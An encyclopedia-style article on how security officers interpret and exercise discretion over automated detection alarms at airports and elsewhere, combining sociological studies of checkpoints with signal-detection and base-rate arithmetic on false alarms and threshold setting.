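# Automated detection alerts and the discretion of security officers

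## What a detection alert says and who has to answer it

An automated detection alert is a signal from a machine that something it has measured meets a preset criterion. Body scanners, baggage X-ray software, face-matching cameras, video analytics (software that picks out events in camera footage) and border risk systems all issue alerts, which are usually called alarms at checkpoints. An officer, a contracted screener or a control-room operator usually has to interpret the alert and decide whether to act, and the rules leave that person considerable discretion in both. Researchers disagree about how much of that discretion automation removes.

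### One alarm at an airport checkpoint

Suppose a traveller with a steel plate in her leg walks through a metal detector. Coils in the frame generate a changing magnetic field, the plate disturbs it, and the electronics convert the disturbance into a number. When the number passes a preset threshold, a lamp lights and a tone sounds. A knife or a heavy belt buckle could produce the same tone.

Airport detectors use metal as a stand-in for weapons, which leads to two kinds of error. The plate causes a false alarm, or false positive, which is an alert when the thing sought is absent, even though the detector has worked as its makers intended. A ceramic blade would cause a miss, or false negative, which is the lack of an alert when the thing sought is present. The share of travellers who carry a weapon is the base rate. The share of alarms that correctly point to a weapon is the positive predictive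 value, and it falls as weapons become rarer. After many false alarms from items such as belt buckles, staff may respond less to the tone, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

The law partly determines what happens after an alert. The European Union's detailed aviation security rules date from 2015 and remain in force, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Under these rules, when a walk-through detector alarms, "the cause of the alarm shall be resolved". The published text doesn't list steps for doing so, though a separate Commission decision contains further provisions. If the screener cannot determine whether the passenger is carrying a prohibited article, staff must either keep the passenger out of the secure area or screen them again "to the screener's satisfaction".

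Settling what an alarm means is generally called alarm resolution, or adjudication for face matches. *Accessible Property Screening Strategy* (Chan, 2019), a presentation for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), divides the work into four steps. Staff first find whatever caused the alarm and take a sample if they need one. They then characterise the material with the tools at hand, decide whether it is a threat, and either clear the person or bag or deny entry. The presentation describes what the TSA wants its staff to be able to do, and a working checkpoint is usually less orderly.

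The officer may begin with a question. Daily Passport, a travel site, lists forgotten keys and loose coins as typical answers, and adds that even sweat can set off a body scanner. If the answer does not resolve the alarm, a search follows. TSA's *What to Know Before You Go* describes the pat-down as the way to resolve alarms from both metal detectors and body scanners. Staff may also test for traces of explosive, and a positive result is a further alarm that leads to more screening.

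The pat-down finds nothing in the case of the steel plate, because the metal is under the skin. The officer has an alarm with no visible cause and an explanation that is hard to verify on the spot. She can release the traveller, search further or refer the case upwards. *The check and the guardianship* (Jobard and Linhardt, 2008) found that agents at Orly airport near Paris, where private contractors do the checking, rarely knew at once what had set off the machine and had to take any suspicion to a public authority.

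An officer overrides the system by waving a traveller on despite an alarm, or by stopping someone when no alarm has sounded. Rules can also allow for the second kind of override. For example, TSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that people in head coverings or bulky clothes may face additional screening. Deference, the opposite of override, means accepting the machine's output without an independent judgement. It is easy to overlook when no alarm sounds, but an officer who then lets a traveller through without looking has still left the decision to the machine.

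The tone at the detector is compatible with a threat, a harmless object, a machine error or an event that is none of the officer's business. This openness to several readings is the ambivalence of an alert. Each family of systems leaves a different question open:

- Metal detectors and body scanners: what set off the machine?
- Baggage X-ray software: what is the object?
- Face-matching cameras: who is the person?
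- Video analytics: does the scene matter?
- Border risk systems: what does a risk flag imply about the traveller?

Some of these questions are harder to settle than others. Opening a bag usually shows what the object is. An identity document can show who the person is, and Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, prefer "assisted" to "automated" because an operator reviews each possible match before anyone acts on it. Whether a man lingering on a platform matters depends on what the operator thinks the camera is for. A risk flag is harder still to settle because it can concern something that has not happened. Kaufmann (2016), in *Security Through Technology*, describes passenger-data programmes that raise alarms on correlations, such as a flight from Islamabad to London combined with a one-way ticket bought shortly before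 departure and a refusal of pork on board. None of these facts is suspicious alone, and searching the traveller's pockets could not confirm or refute the prediction.

### Where an officer's discretion comes from

Most research on discretion starts from a definition in a 1969 book by the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, quoted in *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013). Public officers have discretion when the limits on their power leave them "free to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction". Davis meant the limits that apply in practice, whatever the law says, so an officer whom nobody can supervise has discretion even under a strict manual. The definition includes inaction, so it also covers an officer's choice not to respond to an alarm.

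Davis was mainly concerned with the injustice that loose discretion causes. But as Fussey and colleagues read his analysis, legal rules confine officers' choices and also make room for new ones. The European checkpoint rule, for example, requires staff to resolve every alarm. This removes the choice to ignore an alarm but creates a new one about what counts as resolved.

Jerome Skolnick, a sociologist who studied police work in the 1960s, argued that danger and authority shape a "working personality" that officers bring to their use of discretion. As Joh (2007) summarises in *Discretionless Policing*, officers develop a "perceptual shorthand" for recognising "symbolic assailants", people whose characteristics they associate with lawbreaking because of professional experience rather than proof. Joh points out that doctors and taxi drivers use shorthand too, but they cannot lawfully use force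 on the public at large. Security officers could easily rely on such shorthand when an alarm has no visible cause, because they must judge the traveller's explanation and have little besides the traveller to judge it by.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky traced discretion to the work itself. His *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) grouped police officers with teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with citizens face to face and hand out benefits or sanctions. They have more cases than time, and the routines they invent to cope with pressure and uncertainty become, in effect, public policy. Lipsky thought that rules could not eliminate this discretion, because the work requires both equal treatment and a response to the individual case. A checkpoint with a long queue fits his description well. If screeners routinely respond to metal alarms with a ten-second pat-down, that is in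 effect the airport's policy, regardless of what its security programme requires.

Officers have some discretion because the rules grant it and some because the rules don't cover every case. Hupe separates the freedom that a rule maker grants from the way officers use it, and reports a related distinction by the social work scholar Tony Evans. Discretion de jure is an official right to decide, while discretion de facto is a power to act that may exist only because effective control is missing. TSA states the official right plainly when it tells travellers that "the final decision rests with the TSA officer" on whether an item may pass a US checkpoint. The European rule that staff resolve baggage alarms "to the satisfaction of the screener" also grants discretion de jure.

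De facto discretion covers judgments that no manual can list, such as how thorough to make a pat-down, whether to believe the story about the steel plate, and when to call a supervisor. Officers have more of it where their work is hard to observe. Hupe cites the sociologist Jeffrey Prottas for the general rule that people feel less compelled to comply when they know that checking on them is hard or costly. A supervisor can see that a screener cleared an X-ray alarm after four seconds, but not whether the screener examined the image or merely waited. An agency can withdraw discretion it has formally granted by changing the written rule, but to limit de facto discretion it has to observe officers more closely or redesign the job.

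### Devices that constrain officers and give them choices

Sociologists of security use "ambivalence" more broadly, to describe the technology as a whole. Among the works discussed here, Kaufmann's essay, a review of social research on security devices, explains this sense most fully. The essay argues that a device narrows what officers can do but also gives them choices they did not have before.

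Automated detection first narrows officers' discretion. Engineers build a norm into an object, as road builders do with a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down to protect their suspension. Kaufmann regards airport scanners as close to a pure case of this and reduces them to one instruction: "Violation of the norm will trigger an alarm." The machine measures every passenger in the same way, and an officer's dislike of a face or an accent doesn't affect its magnetic field. It therefore spreads suspicion evenly, which Kaufmann describes with Dominique Linhardt's phrase "democratic machines".

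Yet a device only has an effect when people use it, and users adapt it. Camera operators decide where to point the camera, often based on stereotypes, and which moments to pass on to the police. Some have ignored a worker's theft out of class solidarity and turned the cameras on the executives. Airport staff have less freedom, but some deliberately trigger false alarms on passengers they already suspect. The device was supposed to spread suspicion evenly across passengers, but the false alarm lends authority to an officer's hunch by making it look like a machine's result. Kaufmann concludes from such cases that technology "only rarely" determines procedures strictly.

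Supervisors can also use new equipment to watch the officers who carry it, as with police body cameras. Officers report that they control themselves more while recording, and they also value having their own footage to respond to bystanders' phone videos. Kaufmann treats an officer with a device as a new, "hybrid" actor whose tactics and idea of the job differ from those of an officer without one.

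The accounts of deliberate false alarms come from a popular German book of hand-baggage stories, so they show that such alarms happen but not how often. "Only rarely" is a judgement about a varied literature rather than a count, and many of the vivid examples involve camera operators, who work unobserved and have unusual freedom. The core of the argument does not depend on frequencies, because if a metal alarm leaves open even one choice between two permitted responses, the device has not fixed the procedure. Whether this leeway changes who gets searched, or which weapons get through, would have to be measured.

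### Does automation remove discretion or move it?

By contrast, scholars of public administration have often expected a computer that applies one rule to everyone to leave officials nothing to decide. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this loss of discretion at two Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants once had very wide discretion. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. By the early 1980s staff just pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, and after a new law in 1986 the computer made the decision without them unless the student objected.

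Speeding enforcement changed in the same way. A Dutch police officer used to stop the car, listen to the driver and perhaps give only a reprimand. Under the 1990 system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent a fixed fine. Prosecutors had once reduced fines when a road sign was missing, but even that no longer helped the driver.

Joh wanted this result for traffic policing in the United States. American traffic codes give officers grounds to stop almost anyone. Officers use minor violations as a pretext to look for drugs and guns, and they stop Black and Latino drivers out of proportion to their numbers. The Supreme Court had declined to impose real limits, so Joh proposed that cars transmit their speed and registration data to roadside devices and that tickets follow automatically. This would end pretextual stops, though drivers would also lose the chance to plead with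 a sympathetic officer. The plan would work only if the police largely gave up enforcing traffic law themselves.

Security alerts fit this model badly. A speed camera measures the offence itself, because driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit is the violation, so nothing remains to interpret. A metal detector responds to metal, which is present in some offences but also in many harmless objects, such as belt buckles. The European checkpoint rules are also only partly suited to automation. Bovens and Zouridis observe that if/then rules translate easily into software, while rules that set a goal for the official to pursue do not, and the checkpoint rules combine the two. The rule that staff must resolve an alarm when the machine raises one is easy to automate. But staff must also "reasonably ensure" that no prohibited article gets through, which requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

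The Dutch scholars argued that discretion moves to the designers who turn legal terms into code, rather than vanishing, and they left open whether policing would follow. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later added data analysts to the people who now hold it. They again made no claims about the police, though they noticed similar trends there. They also cite findings that complicate their thesis. Some inspectors behaved strategically to protect their room for judgement, and in some agencies discretion had stayed at the front line but had become harder to see.

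Dutch tax figures suggest that human judgement survives in the cases that an automated system flags. In one of the most automated bureaucracies in Europe, computers decided some 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Fraud-risk rules picked out the rest, roughly 1.1 million, as alerts for an official to handle. Airports have moved in the same direction, since EU rules now let software analyse a cabin-bag image in place of a screener. No screener need look at the image if the software clears the bag, but a bag that it does not clear still requires human judgement.

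There is less evidence on how officials experience the change. De Boer and Raaphorst (2023), in *Automation and discretion*, analysed data on 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation reduced the discretion they felt they had. It also made their enforcement both more legalistic and more accommodating, but the loss of perceived discretion did not explain that change. The literature review *Digital discretion* concludes more broadly that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, raises a different concern, asking what happens when officers lose skills because machines have taken over the tasks that exercised them. Such an officer would still be allowed to override an alarm but would gradually become less able to do it well.

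Automated detection removes some of security officers' discretion and moves some of it to the people who set the alert threshold. Officers no longer make choices about anything the software passes without an alert, but they still judge the alerts themselves. The people who set the threshold decide how weak a signal can trigger an alert, and so how many travellers are sent to an officer.

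## Why most alerts are uncertain: thresholds and rare threats

Detectors score some harmless objects higher than some bombs, so no threshold can separate the two completely, and officers have to interpret the alerts. A lower threshold misses fewer bombs but causes more false alarms. Engineers and psychologists analyse this trade-off using signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

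### Overlapping scores

The National Research Council's *Threat-Decision Paradigm* (1998), an appendix to a report on explosives detectors, applies the theory to baggage. Suppose engineers scan thousands of bags with explosives and thousands without, then plot the scores of each group as a hump. The hump for explosives sits further to the right, but the two overlap. The threshold is a vertical line on the plot, and bags to the right of it trigger an alarm. An alarm is correct, or a hit, if the bag contains explosives, and false if it doesn't. Explosives to the left of the line are misses. Moving the line left catches more explosives but stops more harmless bags, and moving it right does the reverse.

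Most scanners that US airports use for checked baggage rely on computed tomography (CT), a medical X-ray technique. A committee of the US National Academies pointed out in 2013 that CT cannot detect explosives, although the machines are officially called "explosive detection systems". They measure how strongly each object absorbs X-rays, which is close to measuring its density. Martz and Crawford (2009), in *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies*, explain that software compares the density, and on some machines the atomic number, with the values for known explosives. It raises an alarm if the values match and the object is heavy enough. The overlap arises because harmless things such as food and cosmetics can have similar values, so they can trigger the alarm too. The scanner may also split one object into several pieces, each too light to trigger the alarm. Engineers can lower the minimum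 weight to catch the pieces, but then more harmless objects trigger the alarm.

Random variation in the X-rays, clutter, drifting electronics and the sheer variety of luggage all widen the humps. Better equipment can narrow them or push them apart, while moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. The usual measure of separation is d′ (d-prime), the distance between the centres of the two humps in standard deviations. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the formula:

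d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector that catches 90% of threats and alarms on 5% of harmless bags has a d′ of about 2.9. To catch 95% of threats with the same equipment, its operators must accept alarms on 10% of harmless bags.

This calculation assumes that the two humps are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues tested the assumption by having 31 certified airport screeners judge X-ray images, sometimes normally and sometimes with an instruction to call more bags suspicious. The instruction lowered the screeners' d′, which should have stayed the same if the humps were equally wide. Confidence ratings from another 124 officers suggested that threats produce about twice as wide a spread of evidence as harmless bags do, probably because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others. With that spread,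 going from 90% to 95% detection would raise false alarms from 5% to about 18%. Machine scores need not have the same shape, but a supplier who quotes d′ alone may understate how much the last few detections increase false alarms.

### Why rare threats make most alarms false

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm:

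PPV = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

The base rate is p, the share of threats that trigger an alarm is h, and the share of harmless items that trigger one is f.

In a hypothetical example, an airport scans a million bags, ten of which contain a threat. The machine detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless bags. It alarms correctly on nine bags and wrongly on about 50,000, so only one alarm in about 5,600 is correct.

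An alarm still raises the chance of a threat 18-fold, from one in 100,000 to one in 5,600. A bag that triggers an alarm is almost certainly harmless, but it is about 170 times as likely to contain a threat as a bag that does not. *Human Factors* (1999), a National Research Council chapter on the people who operate explosives detectors, calls clearing such a bag potentially dangerous for this reason, and also "emotionally charged".

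Catching more threats barely changes these odds, while reducing false alarms helps much more. Even if the machine caught all ten threats, only one in 5,000 alarms would be correct. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that software for detecting intruders in computer networks needs a very low false alarm rate for this reason, and he called overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on roughly one harmless event in a hundred, and the best on about one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, about one in 110 of the baggage machine's alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it could raise only one false alarm in every 110,000 harmless bags.

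Managers could instead raise the threshold until nearly every alarm is right. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches a minimum number of suspicious attributes. As the minimum rises, false alarms fall very quickly and the PPV approaches 100%, but the system also flags hardly anyone, even among the people it is looking for. For this reason, the paper considers the limit mainly of theoretical interest.

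Alerts about common things are far more reliable. If 5% of bags contained a forbidden bottle of water, nearly half the alarms from a machine with the same error rates would be correct. Laboratory studies often make threats common too, so alarms look more reliable than they are in real screening. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated subway baggage checks with 18 students and put a forbidden item in 30% of the images. The best of the three simulated machines was right in 90% of its judgements, and 27 of every 34 danger alarms were correct. In the million-bag airport, that machine would produce about 100,000 false alarms and nine correct ones.

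Published accuracy figures can hide the problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which deals with tools that flag people as likely to be violent, observes that major validation studies typically report the "area under the curve". This figure summarises performance over all possible thresholds and does not depend on the base rate. The studies rarely report the PPV at the threshold courts use. A judge would need the PPV to know how much weight a flag deserves.

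### Adding the officer

Officers can remove most of the false alarms, but they also dismiss some of the true ones. How these errors combine depends on which bags the officers see. In the US system that Martz and Crawford describe, a checked bag without an alarm goes straight to the plane. If a bag triggers an alarm, an officer views its image and may clear the bag. If she does not, it goes to a room where staff inspect it or test it for traces of explosive.

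If officers in the invented example recognise 80% of the true alarms and clear 95% of the false ones, they and the machine together detect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of threats. Of every ten threats, the machine misses one and the officers dismiss another 1.8 on average. The number of false alarms sent to the inspection room falls from 50,000 to about 2,500, and roughly one in 350 of the bags sent there contains a threat.

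This multiplication works only if the 80% refers to threats on which the machine has already alarmed. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* models the process this way, as a tree in which each branch's probability depends on the branches before it. An officer's score on a general test could therefore be the wrong figure. If the same objects are easy for both machines and people to detect, officers will do better on threats the machine has flagged than on threats in general.

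Elsewhere officers inspect every bag, with the machine's alarms as advice. The joint detection rate is then:

D = m·h₁ + (1 − m)·h₀

- D is the share of all threats that the officer and the machine together detect.
- m is the share of threats on which the machine alarms.
- h₁ is the share of threats that officers recognise when the machine has alarmed.
- h₀ is the share of threats that officers recognise when the machine has stayed silent.

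If h₀ is 50%, the example gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. The extra five percentage points equal half a threat per million bags, and officers must look at 950,000 more images to gain them. If they wrongly stopped 1% of those bags, they would add 9,500 false alarms to the 2,500 that already remain.

Both results are below the machine's own 90%. *Human Factors* warned that the performance of a combined system was "sometimes well below" that of the equipment alone, and advised readers to treat laboratory results for equipment as an upper bound. Officers who see only the bags with alarms can't exceed this bound, because they can't recover a threat that the machine missed. Officers who see every bag can exceed it, but only if they catch more threats that the machine missed than they dismiss after an alarm. In the example, they would have to recognise over 94% of the true alarms to do so.

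Zhou's students worked with one setting that hid every image the machine had judged safe and another that showed all the images with the machine's advice. Students with the least reliable machine found it unacceptable to hide images and felt they had to check the "safe" ones themselves, while those with the most reliable machine were willing to let it decide. Their attitudes fit the formula, since h₀ matters less as m approaches 100%. However, there were only six students at each level of reliability, and most differences in their trust ratings were not statistically significant.

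The officers' own rates also change with the base rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that people detect fewer threats when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At 2%, they look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there and become less willing to report a threat. The cry-wolf effect can lower h₁ further, as *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* found among airport screeners. An h₁ of 80% measured in a laboratory where threats are common is therefore probably too high for an airport, where they are very rare.

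### The threshold as a decision

The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so signal detection theory alone can't determine it. Kaufmann calls the choice a "security economics decision". Managers and suppliers therefore exercise discretion too when they set the threshold, and their choice determines the officers' workload. The table shows the results of four thresholds for the invented detector, assuming ten threats in a million bags and humps of equal width.

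| Threats detected | Harmless bags with an alarm | Alarms per million bags | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9% | 18,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 90% | 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 95% | 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 99% | 27% | 274,000 | 1 in 27,700 |

A manager who raises the detection rate from 90% to 99% catches about one more threat but gives officers more than five times as many alarms. Without extra staff, each alarm gets less than a fifth of the attention, and h₁ may fall enough to cancel the gain.

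For checked baggage in the United States, TSA defines what counts as a possible explosive. According to the National Academies, the agency put a high priority on detection and so has to deal with many false alarms. It estimated that each percentage point of the false alarm rate costs the government millions of dollars a year, mainly in staff time. Suppliers also make some choices within TSA's limits. Martz and Crawford report that some of the features suppliers use to classify objects are proprietary, and that suppliers set the pass mark for the periodic scans that check whether installed machines still work.

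Agencies have not always given much weight to officers' workload in these decisions. *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), a US Government Accountability Office audit of body scanners, found that TSA had set a limit on false alarms but had not made it a key requirement, the kind that can justify rejecting a machine. TSA accepted that false alarms could raise its annual staffing costs but had not studied the effect. Police make the same trade-off when they choose a match threshold, such as 0.55 or 0.59, for face-matching cameras.

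### Why field error rates are hard to know

Managers could set thresholds better if they knew the error rates in daily use, but misses leave no record. A bag that triggers no alarm goes on board, and normally nobody learns what was in it. In the invented example, staff would have to open about 950,000 bags to find the one threat the machine missed.

False alarms are easier to count, since staff handle every alarm, but the count relies on the officer being right. GAO points out that when a pat-down finds nothing, either the scanner alarmed on nothing or the officer missed the object. In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, a 2025 study, an expert reviewed 33,819 X-ray images that both security inspectors and a detection model had judged. The inspectors had cleared 5,313 bags that the model would have rejected, and the expert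 sided with the model on 840 of them, almost one in six. Without the review, those 840 would have looked like false alarms. The results include no contraband that both the inspectors and the model had cleared, perhaps because there was none, or perhaps because the expert missed it too.

Organisations also count false alarms differently. The National Academies committee found that specialists used "false alarm rate" and "probability of false alarm" interchangeably. An airport's false alarm rate includes bags that the scanner could not assess, for example because X-rays could not penetrate an object, whereas the probability concerns how the software classifies a bag that it can read. A dispute in France has shown that people also disagree about what counts as a correct alert from a camera.

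Laboratory tests avoid these problems because the testers know what is in each bag, but the conditions are artificial. Martz and Crawford note that the bags used to certify US scanners contained no fragile, perishable or valuable items, and that the tests left out the officers. They add that the committee on false alarms had heard no evidence that detection in the field matched detection in certification. Machines can also deteriorate after installation. When the Department of Homeland Security tested some deployed trace detectors and bottle scanners in 2015 and 2016, a number no longer met the detection requirements, according to a GAO report covered by Security Magazine.

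To measure how often officers miss threats at work, many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the officer reacts. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that this also gives officers feedback they would otherwise lack, because real threats are rare. But officers also see threats more often with the software, which may make them more alert than they would be without it.

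Drills with dummy bombs test the search as well, if staff carry them out. GAO found that almost half of the US airports with body scanners had reported no results from drills on those machines between March 2011 and February 2013. At the airports that did run drills, the number ranged from 1 to 8,645. TSA headquarters saw only the pass rate, and its officials admitted that an airport could get a high rate by running a few easy drills.

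Much of what agencies do measure stays secret. Kaufmann notes that many organisations consider disclosing either kind of error rate a security risk. Martz and Crawford give TSA's requirements for detection and false alarms only as x, y and z, and GAO removed the scanners' false alarm rates from the public version of its audit. A 2013 X-ray study, *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, reports only relative differences and effect sizes because the performance values were "security confidential".

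Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker who knew which items a scanner misses could choose what to carry. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether managers have set a sensible threshold. They can still be confident that most bomb alarms are false. Suppose one bag in 10,000 held a bomb. Even if a machine caught every bomb and alarmed on only 1% of harmless bags, about one in a hundred of its alarms would be for a bomb.

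Outsiders know much less about how often threats get through. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described a classified audit in which undercover investigators tried to take simulated weapons and explosives past US screeners. The investigators raised serious concerns and asked whether the machines could detect threats in footwear well enough to support the 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. The DHS inspector general also audited TSA's face-matching technology and published a summary in 2026, but Cope and Ladun (2026) report in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* that the detailed findings are classified.

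## Alarms on the body: deciding what set off the machine

When an alarm sounds on a person, the officer has to find out what set it off before she can decide whether it matters. In *Demokratische Maschinen?* ("Democratic machines?", 2000), Dominique Linhardt studied how staff at Orly airport did this. Linhardt did fieldwork there in the first half of 1998, relying mainly on interviews and documents, with some participant observation. The study is therefore a better guide to how officials thought the checks should work than to what screeners did with each passenger.

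### What the machine leaves to the officer

Linhardt describes the checkpoint as combining the abilities of a machine and an officer. Without the machine, the officer would have to pick attackers out of the crowd by intuition. The machine can register a signal, but the officer judges whether it points to a real danger or an artefact, and has the last word on whether there is a threat.

The system's designers had made this task manageable by narrowing it in steps. Nobody can build a detector for terrorists, so the checks look for weapons, and for metal as a sign of them. Linhardt gives the invented example of a passenger with a hand grenade in his bag. The staff don't need to know whether he is a collector or a killer, because he cannot board with it in either case. If he hands it over, he can fly, even if he is a terrorist.

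When an alarm goes off on a passenger's body, the screener has to find the object that caused it, and most objects have an ordinary explanation. The metal detectors at Orly did not sound for passengers carrying less than 20 grams of metal. Above that, the screener asked the passenger to empty his pockets. A thick bunch of keys explained the alarm, and the check ended there. With a heavy cigarette lighter, the screener might need to feel it before accepting that it was an ordinary lighter. If doubts remained, further checks followed.

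The designers had thus fixed one idea of what is normal in advance, at 20 grams, and the screener applied another on the spot. The screener's idea is much harder to write down. An official of the French civil aviation authority told Linhardt that staff checking hold baggage should treat shaving foam in a wash bag as normal, but not shaving foam among the shirts. He added that a suitcase with nothing odd in it could also be suspicious, since a skilled bomber might pack one that way. Under such a rule, an officer can justify looking further at almost anything.

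### How far to look

Jobard and Linhardt later called the stage after an alarm the "investigation". Officers interpret what caused the alarm with more or less confidence. How far they investigate then depends on how important the detail seems and how risky it would be to close the case while still unsure. A screener who is 95% sure that a bulge is a wallet may stop checking on an ordinary day but continue during a bomb threat.

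The opposite danger is never stopping. "You can always go on, but you have to know when to stop," a colonel of the gendarmerie, France's military police force, told Linhardt. According to both studies, the airport dealt with this by setting criteria in advance for what counted as sufficient proof. Such criteria can require an officer to have pockets emptied before a pat-down, but they can't easily define how convincing an explanation has to be, so she relies on her own sense of normality to decide many of the cases that the first checks leave open.

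Staff at Orly also kept no record of the checks. A passenger who left the boarding area and came back went through the whole procedure again, because nothing showed that staff had already cleared him. Jobard and Linhardt regard this as a protection, since a suspicion ends with the check. But anyone whose body sets off the machine every time, such as a traveller with a steel plate in her leg, has to explain why to a new officer on each trip. Without records, nobody can check whether officers investigate some kinds of passenger for longer than others.

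The same study compares the airport with a housing estate at Dammarie-les-Lys, a few miles away. In June 2002, after residents protested over two deaths during police operations, about 250 police officers surrounded one of the estate's buildings and checked the identity of everyone who lived there. Police and residents there often knew one another, and officers directed their suspicion at people. At Orly, Jobard and Linhardt find that technical procedures "blocked" the authorities' discretionary power. This is convincing for the choice of whom to check, since everyone walks through the detector, but less so for the choice of how long to continue a check, which by their own account depends on the individual officer.

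### What "democratic machines" meant

Linhardt's term "democratic machines" means more than the even spread of suspicion that Kaufmann describes. The state must protect passengers both from attack and from its own arbitrary power, and almost all the people it checks are harmless. A fair system must leave them free to move, respect their privacy and spare them groundless suspicion. Linhardt argues that such machines must "become" democratic and that using them correctly is not enough.

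Orly met the demand partly by making suspicion mechanical. Linhardt compares this to Taylorism, the method of splitting factory work into standard motions that any worker can perform. If every screener follows the same steps after the same tone, the suspicion comes from the system rather than from the screener. Orly also limited what staff could see and handle. A metal detector does not show what is in a pocket, and screeners could look inside hand baggage but had to let the passenger open it and could not touch the contents. Linhardt borrows a motto for this from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Emilie Hermant, which amounts to seeing little but seeing it well.

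Linhardt did not think Orly had reached this ideal, and conceded in the epilogue that prejudice about passengers' nationality, appearance, and country of departure or destination was still an everyday matter there. Linhardt described such cases as "grammar mistakes", meaning breaches of the system's own rules, and predicted that they would become rarer as people criticised them. The fieldwork includes no count of who was searched, so it cannot support this prediction. It does show that officials in 1998 already felt obliged to defend the checks as fair as well as effective.

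### Alarms that officers set off themselves

French rules at the time of Linhardt's fieldwork show why an officer might want to fake an alarm. Only police inspectors could start a pat-down on their own initiative, and they needed "objective indications" that a judge could later review. A hunch does not meet that standard but a metal detector's tone appears to, so a stricter standard makes a false alarm more useful to an officer who has only a hunch.

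Kaufmann's claim that airport staff sometimes trigger an alarm on purpose rests on two pages of Achim Lucchesi's 2011 book *Die Bombe is eh im Koffer* (roughly, "The bomb's in the suitcase anyway"). Heyne, a Munich trade publisher, published it for general readers. The book may be an honest account of working life, but it has no stated method, and readers cannot check its episodes against any record.

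There is firmer evidence that staff would find it easy to set off an alarm on purpose. *Nuisance Alarms*, an entry in the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's manual, warns that an operator can trigger a walk-through detector by leaning on the frame, or by standing too close with a radio, a badge or a gun. Large motors, fluorescent lamps and copying machines can also trigger it. The manual treats all of these as accidents to avoid, but an operator who knows about them also knows how to cause an alarm deliberately, and the passenger would have no way of telling.

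Some machines also sound when they have detected nothing. HIAL's *What will happen if the alarm does sound*, a page for passengers at airports in the Scottish Highlands and Islands, explains that the archway may alarm because it has selected someone for a random search, which UK rules require. Staff then swab the passenger's shoelaces. Random selection is in one sense even-handed, since it ignores everything about the traveller. But it also gets passengers used to alarms without a cause, which would make it harder for them to notice an alarm that someone had triggered deliberately.

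A court may be unable to establish afterwards whether an alarm sounded. In one US federal appeals case, screeners at an airport checkpoint ran a magnetic wand over a man named Christian Hartwell, found something in his pocket and asked to see it. It was crack cocaine. Hartwell said that he had set off the walk-through detector, and the government said that he had not, though neither side accused the staff of faking anything. The court upheld the search.

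Nobody has published a count of deliberate alarms. Kirschenbaum, Mariani and colleagues (2012) studied the closest setting in *Airport security*, observing employees at several major European airports. They turned more than 700 descriptive items into scripts and found that both formal and informal factors shaped security decisions. This makes it plausible that officers bend rules in general, but it does not show that any alarms were deliberate. Managers could test for deliberate alarms by comparing alarm rates between officers working the same lane. If one officer's passengers set off far more alarms than a colleague's, the difference would need an explanation.

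### Body scanners and the generic figure

Body scanners change what the officer has to interpret. A metal detector finds only metal. The scanners used at airports today send out millimetre waves, a kind of radio wave that passes through most clothing and bounces off skin, and an object hidden under the clothing alters the reflection. US airports had tested scanners since 2007 and began to use them widely after December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab carried plastic explosive past metal detectors and onto a flight to Detroit.

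At first, the scanner produced a detailed picture of the passenger's body, and an officer in a separate room examined it and told a colleague at the checkpoint where to look. Critics called the pictures naked images. In 2011 TSA responded with software called automated target recognition, which took over the remote officer's job (Kapeller, 2014). *Fixing the Body Scanner* analysed how US newspapers, officials and campaigners argued about the change, and found that replacing the human eye depended on strong trust in the software's ability to detect.

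The software detects anomalies by comparing the reflections from each part of the body with those expected from a body without concealed objects. Where the difference exceeds the threshold, it marks a zone on the screen. The screen shows the same plain outline for every passenger, because the update was meant to keep staff from seeing anyone's body. An officer now sees, for example, a box over the left hip of a cartoon figure.

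This takes Linhardt's ideal of seeing little further than Orly ever did. But the officer has lost evidence that could have cleared the passenger. The remote viewer could see the shape of what had caught her attention, and might recognise a crease in a shirt or the edge of a bandage. The officer beside the generic figure knows only where to search. She cannot see how far the difference exceeded the threshold or whether it has the outline of a knife, so she has to ask or touch. Passengers gained privacy from the remote viewer but became more dependent on the officer who searches them by hand.

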